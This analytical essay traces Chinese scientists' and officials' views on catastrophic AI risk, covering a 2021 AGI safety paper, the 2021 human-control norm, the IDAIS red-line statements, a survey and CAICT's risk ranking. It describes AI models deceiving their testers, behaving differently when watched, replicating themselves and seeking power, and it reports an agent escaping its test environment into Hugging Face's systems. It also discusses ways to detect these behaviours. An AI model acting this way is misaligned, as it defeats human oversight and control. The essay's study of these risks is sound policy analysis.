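| Limit AGI to passive service, without learning on its own initiative | Intrusions on privacy | It conflicts with building AGI that "learns to learn" |
| Set the initial conditions for a controlled intelligence explosion | The catastrophic default | The authors do not say what the conditions are |

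Only the measures on motives and values address the treacherous turn directly. The paper lists four ways to select motives. Direct specification means writing down rules or desired outcomes. Rules such as Isaac Asimov's ban on harming humans leave "harm" and "human" undefined, and a system told to keep people smiling could do so by stimulating their facial muscles. Domesticity means designing a system that wants to limit its own activities. Augmentation means making an agent with good motives more intelligent, though its motives may change in the process. Indirect normativity means giving the AI a procedure for working out the standards itself. The paper raises no objection to domesticity or indirect normativity, but doesn't explain how to build either.

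Their advice on values is harder to follow. They suggested that AGI could acquire values through evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random, score them and keep the best, or through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They also wrote that the human way of acquiring values is so closely tied to the human brain that only a full simulation of a brain could use it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares this passage to a ramble and doubts that it is a serious research proposal. It also notes that the authors wanted meta-learning to help AGI develop human-like consciousness, which is a strange safety recommendation because the paper lists uncontrollable consciousness among its three sources of risk.

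Much of the confusion probably arises because the paper condenses Bostrom's arguments. The four methods of selecting motives, the smiling example and the point about brain simulation are all his. Bostrom had discussed evolution, reinforcement learning and the human way of acquiring values as separate options, and considered the first two unpromising. The call for a controlled explosion whose results stay within an acceptable range also closely follows the start of his chapter on the control problem. The paper's best-known line, about a catastrophic default, therefore restates a foreign book that the paper cites several times elsewhere but not at that point.

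The paper's more original material is closer to engineering. It raised the question of whether noise could disturb the electrical spikes that carry signals in a brain-like computer, so that a medical system might give a wrong diagnosis without anyone knowing why. It proposed a network that holds values and guides a second network, which acts. Explicit rules would apply to the second network because the first would be too complex to restrict. The paper also called for clear, workable safety standards for the design, training and operation of AGI, which it described as the strongest protection against the risks.

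As Sheehan says, the paper's main arguments were not especially new, and it mattered because of Gao's influence in science and politics. The paper is good evidence that by 2021 scientists with access to the leadership knew the argument for catastrophic risk and were willing to publish it under their own names in an official academy's journal.

### The clause and its legal force

On 25 September 2021 the MOST expert committee under Xue Lan released its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, with six basic norms and 18 specific ones. The fourth basic norm, on controllability and trustworthiness, includes a clause that ends "Ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), as translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021).

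Just before this, the clause gives people full power to make their own decisions and the right to accept or refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and to stop an AI system at any time. CSET translates the verb for stopping a system, 中止, as "terminate", although it usually means to suspend or break off.

Sheehan calls the norms the "first hint" that specific worries about frontier AI safety were entering policy discourse. The last sentence of the clause is broad enough to cover a superintelligence, but the rest of the document suggests that the committee was thinking mainly of ordinary products. Under the norms, suppliers should offer users an easy way to leave an AI mode, prepare for emergencies and be ready to help others intervene in a system. In the announcement, the committee named privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as the concerns it had considered.

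The norms do not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the article on agile governance, the committee dropped its 2019 request for research into the future risks of "more advanced" AI, and in another article it asked only for study of the potential risks of AI development in general. This less specific wording would be surprising if the committee had become more worried about AGI since 2019.

People may also have the right to stop a machine without being able to do so. Liu and colleagues treated control over AGI as an unsolved technical problem. The committee listed control as an ethical requirement but did not say how to test for it.

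The norms "shall" be followed by people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. But the committee both issues and interprets the norms, and other bodies "may" write more detailed ones. CSET points out that the document does not specify any enforcement or punishment.

Gao understood this limitation. In *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, a paper on AI ethics in the same journal issue, Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao described ethical norms as soft measures not backed by the state's coercive power. They wanted to combine ethics with policy and law, and expected many of the non-binding rules then emerging abroad to become binding when conditions allowed.

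Something similar later happened with AI ethics in China. The draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* required companies, universities and other developers to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones. Reviewers had to confirm that the technology did not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order, according to CSET's summary. The government released the final trial version in April 2026. CADE's *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence* reports that reviews should focus on matters such as human well-being, fairness and reliability. The measures create a real procedural duty, but these accounts do not link it to the 2021 clause.

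### Did the paper influence the norms?

Judging by the dates, the paper could have influenced the norms. According to the journal's English page for the paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), the journal received the manuscript on 7 April 2021 and put it online on 1 June, less than four months before the norms came out. The committee said it had gone through research, drafting and consultation but gave no dates for these stages, so it may have settled the clause before June. But the academy's project had a 2019 number, so its ideas could have reached the committee before the journal published them.

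The overlap in people is the best evidence for influence. Huang Tiejun, a co-author of the paper, was one of seven committee members DigiChina listed in June 2019. If he was still a member in 2021, he could have suggested the clause. Gao and Xue were also both on the 27-member AI Strategic Advisory Committee that MOST set up in 2017, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Outsiders could approach Xue's committee too. Lee Kai-fu reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting in 2019.

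Xue's own explanations give little sign that he had AGI in mind. In June 2020 he wanted companies to collect less user data and protect it better (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). In an interview on the release of the norms, he warned that small problems might build up until all of society opposed a technology and it could no longer develop. He called innovation and governance two wheels that would drive AI forward together. This is a reason to regulate AI so that the industry can keep growing, and it would hold even if AGI were impossible.

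The wording is weak evidence as well. None of the paper's distinctive terms, such as "intelligence explosion" or "treacherous turn", appears in the norms. The closest verbal match is six characters, 始终处于人类, which mean roughly "always remain within human". The paper uses this everyday wording for results that stay within a range people can accept, while the norms use it for AI under human control. The closest match in substance is the paper's proposal to interrupt an AGI from outside, which resembles the norms' right to stop a system. But emergency stops are a familiar idea in engineering and don't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

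### The international principles

A simpler explanation is that the Chinese clause drew on international AI ethics. The Asilomar principles, which Tan had recommended to the legislators in 2018, include one called "Human Control", under which people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. The European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI list human agency and oversight first among their seven requirements. The Chinese clause combines the same ideas of personal choice, human control and trustworthiness, whereas the 2021 paper contains almost nothing about a user's right to refuse a service.

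Chinese experts knew these texts well. Liu Lu, Yang and Gao discussed the European guidelines and the ethics work of the IEEE, an international engineers' association, and cited Asilomar. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, surveyed the principles that Chinese institutions had published. So even if Huang never mentioned his work on AGI to the committee, he could have brought it the idea of human control from the general literature on AI ethics.

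"Control" also had an everyday meaning in this literature. Liu Lu, Yang and Gao illustrated it with drivers who trusted driver-assistance systems too much, and with a 2019 air accident in which a computer error prevented the pilots from taking back control. Worry about cars and aircraft would have been enough reason for a committee to write the clause.

The international principles explain the 2021 text's rights for people to refuse, leave and stop better than the committee's earlier text or the paper on AGI. The committee's 2019 principles described controllability as a property of systems, and the 2021 text added those rights. The phrase "always under human control" may not have needed a foreign model, however. The committee named only two parent documents for the norms, the State Council's 2017 plan and its own 2019 principles. The 2019 principles already called for AI to be "safe and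 controllable", and someone expanding that into a longer article could have arrived at the 2021 wording.

The clause most likely grew out of general AI ethics and the committee's earlier principles, and the paper was at most an additional influence. The committee's drafts or records could change that judgement if they came to light. Published sources do not show who wrote the clause, whether Huang took part in the drafting, whether any drafter had read the paper, or whether the committee meant the clause to cover machines more capable than people. These gaps matter more than they would for most soft law, because Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same wording in October 2023.

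## Joint statements by Chinese and foreign scientists, 2023–2025

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese warnings about catastrophic AI risk mostly took the form of essays, talks and journal papers by one author or a small group. Within a year of the release, some of the country's best-known computer scientists had signed public statements making demands of governments and companies, usually together with foreign colleagues. ChatGPT could hold a conversation and write software, which weakened Lee Kai-fu's reply to Hawking that nobody could get from the science of the day to a machine capable of escaping human control. It added nothing to the argument that such a machine might escape.

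In spring 2023 an open letter called for AI laboratories to pause work on more powerful models. Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), told Knight (2023) that a number of Chinese scientists had signed it, including the academy's director. Zhang himself expected more Chinese work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend), but he said the academy had long focused on more immediate risks and that "smarter models can actually make things safer". A smarter model may well understand its instructions better, but it won't necessarily follow them.

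### The Beijing forum of June 2023

BAAI held its annual conference on 9 and 10 June 2023. Synced (2023) listed four Turing Award winners among the speakers. The second day included a forum on AI safety and alignment. According to the programme in Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman would speak, Andrew Yao would talk with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, would close the forum.

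Altman called for global cooperation on guardrails for powerful AI and said that China had some of the world's best AI talent to contribute (Global Times, 2023). In Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell names the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies as the most important concern.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening ceremony, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. The safety forum was the next day, so he may not have heard Russell or Hinton. China later sent Wu to the British summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration.

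Later that month the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, took up the forum's theme in an English article. *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) begins by stating that AI systems need to be "safe, controllable, and aligned with human intentions and values". "Safe, controllable" was already an official slogan, and the rest of the phrase comes from technical safety research. The article was written for foreign readers, so it is better evidence of how China wanted to present itself than of what the ministry planned to do.

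### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Britain organised it as one of the main events of its month-long Council presidency. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed the UN secretary-general, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi as the expected briefers.

Zeng told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. In the short term, he said, people had not found a way to protect themselves against AI that exploits human weakness. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and finding them might take decades. His text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), suggests that people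 may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

This assumes that a superintelligence would weigh reasons and might judge people by their conduct. If its goals instead came from its training, better human behaviour would protect people only if it changed that training. The short-term claim is also poorly supported, because Zeng did not explain how human weakness would lead to extinction.

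He wanted "sufficient, effective and responsible" human control over all AI-enabled weapon systems. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (2023) lists cognitive overload as one thing to avoid. An operator who has to approve too many decisions too quickly has only nominal control.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that AI was a "double-edged sword" and should not become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). He also wanted the UN to have the central role in coordinating guiding principles. China would have reason to want that whether or not it expected superintelligence, so the meeting is poor evidence that the government had adopted Zeng's view of extinction.

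### "Managing extreme AI risks"

Four scholars at Chinese universities helped write the best-known academic warning of that year: Yao, Xue Lan, the political scientist Gao Qiqi, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu. Their foreign co-authors included Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. The first version appeared on 24 October 2023, a week before the British summit (Mukherjee 2023, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter*). The journal *Science* published a revised version in May 2024.

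*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) began with the speed of development. Each year, investment in training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If all the extra money went into computing, the effective computing power behind the best models would grow roughly tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). Computing power is only an input, though, and the paper says nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop.

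The argument about loss of control starts with training. Developers reward a system for doing what they want, but the reward rarely captures everything they want and the training data never covers every situation. The system may therefore learn a goal nobody intended. It could pursue any such goal better with money, people's trust and copies of itself on other servers. People might also hand over power to AI systems, because an organisation that checks every AI decision could lose to competitors that do not.

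This argument does not require a conscious machine. It fills a gap in Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper on strong AI and addresses an objection Chinese sceptics had raised since 2016. It is less convincing about probability. Flawed training could produce a harmful goal, but the error might not be large enough, or the system capable enough, to threaten humanity.

The paper's most quoted demand is that major technology companies and public funders spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. The one-third target is a round figure and would be difficult to audit. The research areas that count towards it include making systems behave predictably in new situations, which companies need for their products anyway, so a company could meet part of the target by relabelling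 existing work.

Under the paper's plan, governments would require developers to register frontier systems, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and open their models to outside auditors from the start of development. Developers would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay within acceptable limits. Governments would be prepared to license or halt the development of systems that could get around human control.

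Tsinghua's school of public policy printed a Chinese translation beside the English text of Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). The translation keeps the demand that at least one-third of AI R&D budgets go to safety and ethics, as well as the power to halt development, but it omits whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It also changes the demand that governments "license" the most capable systems to one that they "manage" (管理) their development. The translation is loose in other places too, so these changes may be the result of haste, but an official who read only the Chinese would have seen a milder set of demands.

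### From Ditchley to Shanghai

A few days before the paper first appeared, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). More than 20 scientists and governance experts met from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to Tsinghua University, only some of them signed a joint statement. Four of the signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng.

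The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, attracted a much wider group. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 13 signatories based in China. They include Xue Lan; Huang Tiejun, who had co-written the 2021 paper; and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Company figures also signed, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

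The Chinese signatories in Venice that September were again mostly academics, with some from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, two managers from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed this time. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory co-hosted the meeting, attended but is not on the published list of signatories. Yao is the only scholar working in China who signed all four statements.

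| | Ditchley, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Misuse and loss of control in the coming decades | Systems that cross five red lines | States unprepared for risks that could arrive at any time | Existing systems that deceive their developers |
| What developers must do | Register models, accept audits and satisfy regulators | Register models and large training runs, and show that no red line will be crossed | Make a safety case above set thresholds, subject to independent audit | Pass mandatory safety tests and accept monitoring before and after release |
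| International element | Cooperation on shutting down dangerous systems | Access to world markets only for countries that meet a common standard | A body linking national safety authorities, with research on verification | A body to coordinate standards and verify red lines |
| Safety spending | One third of developers' AI R&D, and at least the same proportion from governments | One third for both | Global funds growing to a "significant fraction" of AI R&D | Not among the three main calls |

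The signatories asked for more mechanisms at each stage but became less specific about money. IDAIS (2023) called for the immediate termination of any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, but didn't say where the lines should be. The Beijing signatories specified some of these lines. In Venice, the signatories addressed how to prove safety, and defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a design is safe. No accepted method can yet do that for a large model, so a regulator who took the definition literally would have to refuse every advanced system.

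The statements' language became less dramatic. The Ditchley and Beijing signatories wrote of "existential" risk, while IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers to catastrophic outcomes. The Shanghai signatories turned from future machines to current evidence, saying that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They also wanted systems that are safe by design, instead of safeguards added afterwards. In its report on the Shanghai statement (2025), Huanqiu told Chinese readers that the Beijing consensus had been about keeping the industry under tight control, whereas the new one was about aligning and controlling general AI.

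A fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on misuse. Tsinghua University's news report on the London meeting (2026) prints the full statement, in which the signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked the United States and China in particular to help coordinate prevention, and wanted a legal compact under which the most dangerous capabilities would trigger testing and delayed release. The statement describes loss of control as one of the broader risks ahead.

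### The five red lines and how to detect a breach

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that AI systems should not do or be able to do. The signatories asked for testing methods but did not specify the tests, so the procedures below are only examples of what a regulator might try.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A tester could put a model in a sealed network with ordinary software tools and see whether it installs a working copy of itself on another machine. After release, the operator could watch for large unexplained data transfers and computing jobs that nobody ordered. Improvement is harder to police because programmers already use AI to help build later AI, and the developer stays within the rule as long as an engineer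 approves and assists with each change, even if the engineer understands little of it.

**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Testers could set a task, leave administrator passwords or spare funds within reach, and check whether the system takes more than the task needs. The word "unduly" makes violations hard to judge, since a trading program, for example, is supposed to accumulate money.

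**Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Researchers can test for this by comparing people who use an AI system with people who have only the internet. By 2026 the London signatories could cite controlled studies in which AI gave substantial help with writing virology protocols. But turning a written protocol into a weapon takes further steps, and nobody can safely test the final ones.

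The Beijing meeting's red line on cyberattacks was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Testers can check for this ability by running a model against a replica of a company's network. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If they were right, some systems had probably approached or crossed the red line about two years after the Beijing meeting.

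**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. Testers can compare a model's behavior with and without signs that it is being tested, or look for evidence of deception inside the model. Deception is the hardest breach to detect and matters most for the rest, because a system that fully crossed this line would pass the tests for the other four.

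A model can pass a safety test and fail later even without deceiving its evaluators. Bengio and colleagues warned that evaluations can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because the model may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. The Venice signatories proposed early-warning thresholds in response. For example, if a model completed three of the five steps needed to copy itself, the regulator could require a full safety case before training continued.

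Checking for a breach in another country also requires access. The Venice signatories suggested independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. These techniques still needed research and would work only if rival governments allowed the checks. Meaghan Tobin reported that the signatories also wanted countries to be able to discuss risks without making companies share proprietary information with competitors.

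### Routes to Chinese officials

Yao's influence comes from his reputation. He spent thirty years at leading American universities, won the Turing Award, and returned to China in 2004, where he founded a highly selective programme at Tsinghua whose graduates have started leading AI companies. According to Sheehan, Yao began speaking publicly about AI safety around 2020 and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that in July 2025 he said AI could improve lives everywhere if its safety was governed well, and promoted Shanghai as a centre for safety governance.

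Xue had a more formal channel into policy through the science ministry's expert committee. He chaired the group that wrote the 2021 clause on human control, then signed the extinction warning two years later and the Beijing red lines after that. His signatures do not show what he meant by the earlier clause, but after 2023 the ministry had an adviser who had publicly endorsed concern about catastrophic AI risk.

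On the second day in Beijing, the scientists also presented the red lines directly to senior officials and company heads, including Lee Kai-fu, who had by then founded an AI company. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The scientists presented the Shanghai statement in the same way. Neither the Beijing account nor the Shanghai one names the officials or their ministries, and officials may express enthusiasm for a Turing laureate's proposal without committing to act on it.

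The most suggestive link is between the Shanghai statement and CAICT's safety benchmark. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying signed the statement, which was mainly about deception. About seven months later, CAICT added deception and loss of control to the benchmark. But Wei and Hu may have signed because CAICT was already planning such tests, and the Shanghai signatories were themselves drawing on a growing body of research on deception.

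Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day the Ditchley meeting opened, so neither that meeting's statement nor the paper can have prompted the initiative's clause on human control. The June forum and Zeng's briefing came early enough to have influenced it, but so did the 2021 norms, which used almost the same words. The one-third demand does not appear in any of the official Chinese texts that Sheehan discusses.

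### Whose agenda was it?

Foreign organisations arranged much of this activity. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, organised the first meeting together with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, which was set up to run the dialogues, hosted the later ones with local partners. If foreign partners chose the subject and the guests, the Chinese signatures might show only that the signatories were willing to agree.

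Huang, Zhou Zhihua, Zhao Tingyang and Zeng had all addressed catastrophic AI risk by 2019, so they did not first learn of it from the foreign organisers of the 2023 meetings. Huang and his co-authors did, however, take much of their 2021 argument from Bostrom. Huang and Zeng later signed the Beijing red lines.

Chinese scientists and institutions also helped organise the dialogues. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the four initiators of IDAIS. BAAI was a partner in the Beijing meeting, and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the one in Shanghai.

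The objection is more persuasive about specific demands. Chinese experts who issued warnings before 2023 called mainly for research, ethical principles, technical safeguards and international cooperation. Compulsory registration of models, safety cases and a fixed share of R&D spending entered the Chinese debate largely through the joint statements. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell which signatory proposed what.

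The phrase "global public good" did pass between the two sides. The Ditchley signatories used it to describe AI safety, meaning that safety benefits everyone and deserves shared funding. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of Chinese policy advisers used the idea in the title of their report, and applied it to risk-assessment tools and libraries that governments could pay for and share. Two months later the Venice signatories, who included researchers from the laboratory, used the phrase as the title of their statement.

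Concordia AI helped such ideas circulate, though it is not among the named hosts of any IDAIS meeting. Its founder, Brian Tse, presented Chinese views of AGI to a foreign audience in 2019 and signed the Shanghai statement. According to Concordia AI, in December 2023 it chaired a session on frontier AI safety at a conference run by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with the senior computer scientist Zhang Bo among the guests. Because the organisation helps choose the speakers at some of the events its newsletter covers, Chinese concern may look more widespread from abroad than it is.

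## How far Chinese experts and companies share the concern

The IDAIS organisers chose whom to invite, so the signatures on the statements cannot show how common the worry is among Chinese researchers in general. Zeng Yi tried to find out two years before the first meeting, with a survey on whether people can and should build strong AI.

### A survey from before ChatGPT

Zeng and Sun's survey, reported in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021 and received 1,032 valid responses to its 13 questions. Anyone with the link could answer, and the researchers shared it through their own WeChat feeds and groups of friends. With help from Huang Tiejun, they also reached experts through BAAI and three professional societies. Sixty-three respondents held fellowships or other honours from these bodies. About 29 per cent of respondents worked in AI, as scholars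 or developers, and another 27 per cent in other natural sciences. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences made up 5 per cent, and the rest had other occupations.

"Strong AI" in the questionnaire covered both human-level AI and superintelligence.

| Opinion | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI can be achieved | Over 76% of those working in AI, with little difference in other fields | 80.65% |
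| People should develop it | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| It poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| It can coexist harmoniously with people | About 69% | 69.35% |

The second and third rows add up to more than 145 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent thought both that strong AI endangers human existence and that people should build it anyway. Few respondents, then, agreed with Zhou Zhihua that researchers should leave strong AI alone. Supporters expected it to raise productivity, take over tedious work and help prevent natural disasters. In answers to an open question about the risks, respondents mentioned uncontrollability most often, and many also worried about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor.

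The respondents did not think the danger was close. The most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by after 2120. Among the respondents with honours, 27 per cent expected no autonomous AI before 2030, and 21 per cent expected it to reach the level of a fruit fly at most by then. Fewer than 5 per cent, about three people, thought it could reach the human level by that date. People who worked in AI were keener on developing strong AI than the others and less likely to see an existential risk in it.

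These percentages describe the people who answered and are not a safe guide to the views of Chinese AI researchers as a whole. An open link attracts people who already care about the subject, and the friends of researchers who study long-term AI risk probably care more than most. The results for the experts with honours also rest on very few answers. Even in a random sample of about 60 people, a result of 72 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap between the experts and everyone else on existential risk may be due to chance. The question about risk did not ask how large it was, so a respondent who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could give the same answer as one who put it at one in two.

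The survey shows that hundreds of Chinese respondents, including dozens of recognised experts, called strong AI an existential risk more than a year before ChatGPT and two years before the joint statements. No published survey since then appears to have asked Chinese researchers the same questions. The evidence for later years is mostly individuals' public statements, which overrepresent people who like to speak publicly.

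### Arguments among the experts

Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen want a large shift of effort towards safety now. Yao endorsed a demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Zhou, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "AI-45° Law", which says that capability and safety should grow at the same rate, following a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other.

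The image shows the imbalance clearly, but it is hard to turn into a rule because safety and capability have no common unit. If a model's score on a mathematics test rises from 60 to 80, nobody can say how much safer it has to become to stay on the line. Safety might also need to grow faster than capability if each gain in capability makes a system much harder to control.

Zhou's more detailed plan sorts safety techniques into three layers. Developers first train a model to behave roughly as they want, then add ways to intervene in what it does, and finally get it to reflect on its own actions and values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions some of the sorting and notes that several of the techniques, such as ways for people to supervise systems smarter than they are, are still research goals. Zhou has also called for a move from making AI safe to making "safe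 AI", but the model his laboratory trained to demonstrate this, SafeWork-R1, went through much the same training as other advanced language models.

Huang Tiejun fears AGI but is equally ambitious for it. He has said it frightens him that AI "learns pretty much everything under the sun" and works thousands of times faster than people. He has consistently forecast that around 2045 AI will be able to do anything a person can, and he wonders "what will be left for us to do?" after that. He has also described the core mission of AGI as guarding human civilisation and expanding it into space.

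Huang, who chairs BAAI, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. In a mid-2025 interview he said the right response to the risks was to speed up defences. He compared AI to a spear and said people should build stronger shields rather than dull the point. This makes sense for cyberattacks, since a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them. It is less convincing for loss of control, where people may not be able to trust the AI systems they use for defence. Huang has also called for "investing as much in responding to risks" as in development, though he doubted that it would happen. BAAI itself has not produced much safety research.

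Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people used to expect loss of control only when machines came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks whose behaviour engineers cannot fully explain or predict. That is a real defect, but it is not loss of control in the catastrophic sense, because people can still switch such a system off. Zhang was then more worried about deepfake fraud and dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons.

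Zhang also argues that if people want intelligent machines, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must allow them some freedom and initiative. On this view, better engineering will never remove the problem entirely. But people also give employees freedom and can still overrule or dismiss them, so they may still be able to stop a machine that has initiative. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for securing AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress their defects.

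Gao Wen co-wrote the 2021 paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, and by 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility. The two views are compatible, and the second does not imply indifference to the risk. Someone who holds both will want research on control to continue but will see little reason to restrict today's models. Whether that is prudent depends on how far off AGI is, and since 2021 AI has come much closer to being able to design AI.

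### Doubts in the companies

Company leaders sound less worried than the academics. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, observes that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not warn about human extinction as Sam Altman did in 2015. He writes that their companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but with less computing power and slower progress than their American rivals. They therefore think runaway progress is still far off and, if anything, are trying to go faster.

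Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has publicly made a similar argument. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that American developers were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". He also acknowledged the need for balance, according to the Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), which reports these remarks. Speeding up to feel the risks is a poor plan for dealing with loss of control, because a company that waits until it can feel that risk may have little time left to respond. Chan also describes the best Chinese models as nearly as powerful as the American ones and likely to pose many of the same risks. If so, the gap is smaller than Xu suggested.

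Chan's generalisation has exceptions. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the red lines in Beijing in 2024, including those on self-replication and power seeking. At the AI summit in Seoul that May, however, he said that safety might not be the most urgent problem, although it was extremely important and companies should prepare for it.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI sees less of a divide. "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks," he said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, but they differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". That difference may still be large, since two ministries with the same list of risks can act quite differently if one puts loss of control at the top and the other puts it near the bottom.

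### CAICT's ranking

The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, has published such an order of priorities. In a 58-page report in November 2025, it weighed each risk by the severity of the harm, the likelihood that it will happen, and the maturity of the technology involved. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the result:

- Harms that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems have high priority.
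- Data leaks from chatbots in some industries have medium priority, because they are likely but less severe.
- Loss of control over AGI, together with AGI becoming aware of itself, has "medium-low priority". CAICT considered the possible harm very severe, but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology.
- Risks from applications that are still experimental, or that could do only limited harm, may have low priority.

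CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring of the danger and technical preparation for it. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the four authors were affiliated with CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The ranking is therefore probably better evidence of how working officials see the subject than a Turing laureate's signature is.

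One practical argument for this method is that a regulator with a small staff can test a chatbot for data leaks today but has no AGI to test. But the method has two weaknesses. A technology that is far from maturity is also unlikely to cause harm soon, so CAICT partly counts the same fact twice against loss of control. The method can also underrate a disaster that is unlikely but very large. A hypothetical accident with a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year and a toll of a billion people would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year, far more than most of the familiar harms that would rank above it.

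The ranking also ties loss of control to AGI. In July 2026, according to The Korea Times, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agent did not have to be AGI to escape control, though the harm was far from catastrophic.

CAICT did much more work on cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get round safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. The report does not discuss biological or chemical weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about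 such risks.

CAICT has tested for more extreme behaviour only intermittently. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI found that the quarterly update a year later covered only hallucination (a model making things up). Tests for deception and loss of control returned to the benchmark in February 2026.

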